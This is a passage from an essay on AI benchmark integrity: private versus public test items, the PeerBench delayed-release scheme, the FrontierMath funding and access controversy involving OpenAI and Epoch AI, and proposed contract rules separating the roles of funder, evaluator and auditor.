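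A biased choice of items can be very hard to see. Suppose a maker has 1,000 candidate bugs. Systems A and B both repair 400 of them, A alone repairs another 100, and B alone repairs a different 100, so each system scores 50%. The maker then drops 50 of the bugs that only B can repair, because their reports seem vague. On the remaining 950, A scores 52.6% and B scores 47.4%. This could happen by accident, for instance if the maker rereads only the bugs that A failed to repair. Every remaining item may be sound, so an auditor would have to see the discarded bugs to notice the problem.

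Wohnig and colleagues describe how the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This selection rule puts those five models at a disadvantage against any later one, but readers can allow for that because they know the rule.

### Private items, public design

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues proposes keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method of combining results into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The maker of the invented benchmark would publish the definition of its task population and any studies of whether its scores predict useful repairs,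 but hide the bugs and the tests.

Part of their case comes from economic theory. They treat benchmarking as a game in which the maker sets the rules and the developer then decides where to put its effort. In a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, the person setting the rules announces two possible sets of weights and later picks one at random. For example, the earlier system scores 55% if repositories count equally and 46% if they count by their number of bug reports. A second system repairs 51% of the bugs in every repository. If the maker announces equal weights, a developer will prefer to build the first system. If a coin toss will decide the weights, the first system averages 50.5% and the second always scores 51%, so a developer who dislikes risk will build the second.

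Truong and colleagues also cite Braverman and Garg, who showed that an evaluation needs some randomness to best balance accuracy against the effort people waste on manipulating it. A hidden test set that keeps changing adds this randomness, because the same system may score differently on two submissions.

Other models in their review, however, show drawbacks to hiding the rule. Ghalme and colleagues found that it can make an evaluation less accurate when the evaluator doesn't know what the people being evaluated believe about the rule. Bechavod and colleagues found that when groups pool their results to work out a hidden rule, some can learn more than others. Developers could also pool their results to learn about a fixed hidden test set.

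None of these models is about AI benchmarks, and most concern hiding the scoring rule, so they give only indirect support for hiding the items. The better reason to hide items is that AI models can memorise them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can be an advantage if developers respond by really improving their systems. Telling developers that the benchmark covers bugs in established Python projects encourages useful work, but giving them the 500 holdout bugs encourages them to tune their systems to those bugs.

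For the same reason, the method of combining results should be part of the public design, although Truong and colleagues count it as content. A reader who doesn't know how the repositories are weighted can't tell what 50% means. The maker could publish the score under both sets of weights. That would give developers a reason to do well on both without keeping the weights secret.

### Five tests compared

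Truong and colleagues compare the SAT, the American university admission test, with four AI benchmarks:

| Test | Items | Published design | Their rating of trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (College Board) | Secret | Detailed specifications and validity studies | Not rated |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test (NIST) | Secret, often even after the test | Protocols and reports, but few details of the tasks | High |
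| SEAL (Scale AI) | Secret | Broad categories of tasks | Moderate |
| HELM (Stanford) | Public, except for some medical items | Full documentation | High |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users | Ranking method and open logs | Medium to high |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and six of the seven researchers are at Stanford, which produces HELM.

The SAT comes closest to their proposal. The College Board publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades for different groups of students, so outsiders can judge the test without seeing next year's questions. The owner of the invented benchmark could publish similar studies of whether higher-scoring systems produce more repairs that maintainers accept. But the benchmark's questions are harder to keep secret, because the owner of a hosted model receives every prompt in full, while students remember only a few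 questions.

NIST and Scale AI both keep their test items secret, yet Truong and colleagues trust NIST more. NIST has no commercial stake in the results, whereas Scale AI ranks models and also sells training data to AI companies. That data could resemble the tasks in its tests, which would favour its customers even if no test item leaked. Chatbot Arena's method is public, but some companies could test many model variants and publish the best, as described earlier.

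### The case for publishing everything

Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a benchmark can conceal bias and favours people with inside access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new items. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro supports their first point. OpenAI could read the public items and show that about 30% of them were broken, but nobody outside Scale AI can easily check the private ones.

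Openness works best for problems that nobody has solved yet. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks contains 68 mathematics problems that were all unsolved as of August 2026. Published solutions will eventually get into training data, but Epoch can leave out any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. The bugs in the invented benchmark already have published fixes, so the maker can't use this method without collecting new bugs for every test.

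### Releasing the items after the test

Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise called PeerBench, which keeps items secret during a test and publishes them afterwards. Several independent *validators* write the tests, and a round works like this:

1. Each validator writes a private test set and publishes its hash.
2. The validator runs the registered models on the set and publishes hashes of their answers. It can also publish a preliminary score.
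3. A public source of random numbers selects some of the items, which the validator then reveals. Other validators check them against the hash and run the models on them again.
4. At the end of the round, after about a month, validators publish all the items and answers. Those items never count towards a score again.
5. Validators rate one another's test sets, and better-rated sets get more weight in the final scores. A validator who cheats can lose a deposit.

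The hashes prevent a validator from swapping questions after seeing the results, but they can't show whether the validator sent the questions to a friendly company beforehand. PeerBench reduces this risk by scoring only models released before the validators write the tests, but a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. Another weakness is that the rating system rewards agreeing with the majority, because validators gain standing as reviewers when their ratings are close to the final ones.

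PeerBench is still a prototype. Wohnig and colleagues leave a scoring system that resists collusion to future work, and they acknowledge that good tests are too hard to write to discard them all after one use. If the invented benchmark needed 500 new bugs every month, its maker would have to prepare 6,000 a year and link each month's scores to the next month's to compare them.

Delayed release already works on a small scale. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems between 2 and 5 October. Thirty experts met on 8 and 9 October to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On 14 October, the project published the problems, human and AI solutions, referee reports, costs and logs, so anyone could check the grading. But a test with only ten problems gives imprecise results. The best system solved nine and GPT-6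 Astra on its own solved seven, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The invented benchmark could release its items gradually through the renewal plan described earlier. Outsiders could then check every item within two and a half years, while the current items stayed secret.

### What happened with FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI said that its model o3 had scored about 25%. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. The public did not learn until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

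Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set, which Epoch was still finishing.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
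- Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, publicly apologized in response to one contractor's complaint on the forum LessWrong. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly.

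The first explanations were also imprecise. Besiroglu described the holdout set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but under the terms above OpenAI would get the problems, though not the solutions. A company with the problems could train its model on similar ones or pay mathematicians to solve them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's side mentioned a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't train on the materials, and a commenter urged Epoch to get that in writing.

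The 25% score wasn't independent either. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as writing that OpenAI had used the dataset to test o3 itself and that Epoch hadn't yet verified the result. Romer calls the affair the "collapse" of FrontierMath. That goes too far, because Epoch kept some solutions back and can compare scores on the two groups of problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* do this for two OpenAI models. (Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.)

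| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in the first result, and found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. But these comparisons had little power to detect overfitting. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap is in the direction overfitting would produce, and its 95% range runs from about −5 to 25 points. In Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems, probably because those problems are easier for them. If so, overfitting on the other 28 problems would only make the gap smaller. Neither Google nor Anthropic has had OpenAI's access, so Epoch could learn more by testing their models on both groups and calculating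 the excess gap as in the earlier example.

Secrecy also limited who could find mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 version, released more than a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. If Epoch had picked the 12 problems it made public at random, about five would probably have been faulty, and outsiders could have warned that the rest of the benchmark needed checking.

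OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of this benchmark. Epoch set different terms for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns these unsolved problems and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. Anyone can buy access, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

These terms are much better, because every company gets the same offer and the public knows who has accepted it. A buyer could still use a checking program to search for wrong answers that the program accepts, so Epoch counts a problem as solved only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution.

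Epoch's other interests should also be disclosed. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* states that it has contracts with large AI companies and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. The page gives dates and amounts for large donations, but it lists OpenAI's work on FrontierMath as a collaboration and gives no amount. None of this shows that Epoch's results are biased, but readers who see only a score on a chart won't know about these interests.

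### Rules for the invented benchmark

Suppose an AI company offers to pay for the 1,200 repair tasks. The maker can accept the money if the contract keeps the main roles apart:

| Role | What they may see | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | The design, the budget and published scores | See hidden items, delay results or veto disclosures |
| Item writer | Only the repositories they work on | Work for a tested developer at the same time |
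| Evaluator, who also runs the grader | All items in use | Sell training data or advice to tested developers |
| Tested developer | The development set and its own results | Choose hidden items or withdraw a bad result |
| Auditor | All items, discarded bugs and logs | Work for the funder or a tested developer |

A funder that is also a tested developer has to accept the limits in both rows. A small project that can't separate every role should state the overlap next to the scores. One sentence would have been enough for FrontierMath: "OpenAI paid for this benchmark, owns the problems and has most of the solutions."

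The remaining rules cover what happens once the benchmark is running.

**Access.** The evaluator logs who opened which hidden items and when, including any company whose hosted model or grader received them. With this log, the evaluator can identify which scores need a warning after a leak. It can also publish exact figures on who had access, as Epoch did when it stated that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of 290 problems.

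**Registered runs.** A developer registers a released system before the evaluator tests it, and the evaluator publishes the result even if it is bad or the run fails. NIST's AITE also posts every system's results. The evaluator publishes only the number of variants tested during development, not their results.

**Appeals.** A developer who sees only an overall score can't identify which bugs the grader got wrong, but can ask for a review. Engineers then regrade 20 of the developer's failures and 20 of its passes, chosen at random, without knowing who submitted them. Regrading only the failures would push scores up.

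**Corrections.** If a test proves faulty, the evaluator regrades all systems and publishes the old and new scores. When Epoch found errors in two Tier 4 problems, it changed the scores of five OpenAI models or settings. Each of the set's 48 problems was worth about 2 points.

**Audits.** Once a year, a public source of random numbers picks 50 holdout bugs, two from each repository, so that neither the evaluator nor the auditor can choose convenient ones. If 30% of the items are faulty, the auditor's estimate will have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a seriously flawed benchmark from one with a few bad items. The auditor also reads a sample of the discarded bugs. In October 2026, Epoch launched an auditing initiative called Benchmark Reviews, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.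 Epoch could audit the invented benchmark, but someone else would have to audit FrontierMath.

**Version changes.** Three named people, none of them employed by the funder or a tested developer, approve each new version and publish their reasons. The evaluator can suspend a leaked item immediately but needs their approval to replace it.

Wohnig and colleagues suggest funding this work through modest submission fees and public money, with an organisation such as NIST or MLCommons as host. Fees are safest if every developer pays the same amount before seeing its result. Otherwise, the evaluator has a reason to please its best customers.

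### What current guidance asks for and whom it binds

NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations (AI 800-2) is voluntary, as is the July 2026 advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An evaluator who follows the network's warnings about differences between hosts and about tuning on reported items will get a more accurate score, but readers still won't learn from those warnings who owns the items or who paid for them.

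*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and presents a reporting framework for evaluators that follows an evaluation from design to publication. Separate groups of items cover splits and holdouts, contamination and gaming, and access to the data. For the invented benchmark, useful answers would include the size of each set, who can see it and how many times each developer has received a score.

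Evaluators don't have to fill in every field, because Reuel and colleagues wanted a partly completed card to be useful too. They also left separate preregistration systems to record some decisions made before a test, such as commitments to a protocol. A card can therefore link to a plan without showing whether the evaluator followed it.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields they checked. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some missing details may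 exist where the automatic collection didn't reach, but a reader would have trouble finding them too.

The cards also record whether the developer, a third party or both ran the evaluation. This is useful but doesn't show who owns the benchmark. When Epoch tests an OpenAI model on FrontierMath, the evaluator is a third party, even though OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has many of the answers. To disclose this, the cards would need separate fields for the funder, the owner and everyone with access to the hidden items.

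Contracts make these rules binding. OpenAI's contract limited what Epoch could disclose, and a different contract could have required disclosure from the first day. NIST can use its participation agreement to set conditions for developers who choose to enter its face-recognition tests. The maker of the invented benchmark can put the rules on access, publication and appeals into its agreements with the funder, the item writers and the developers. A buyer can ask for a copy of those terms before relying on the score.
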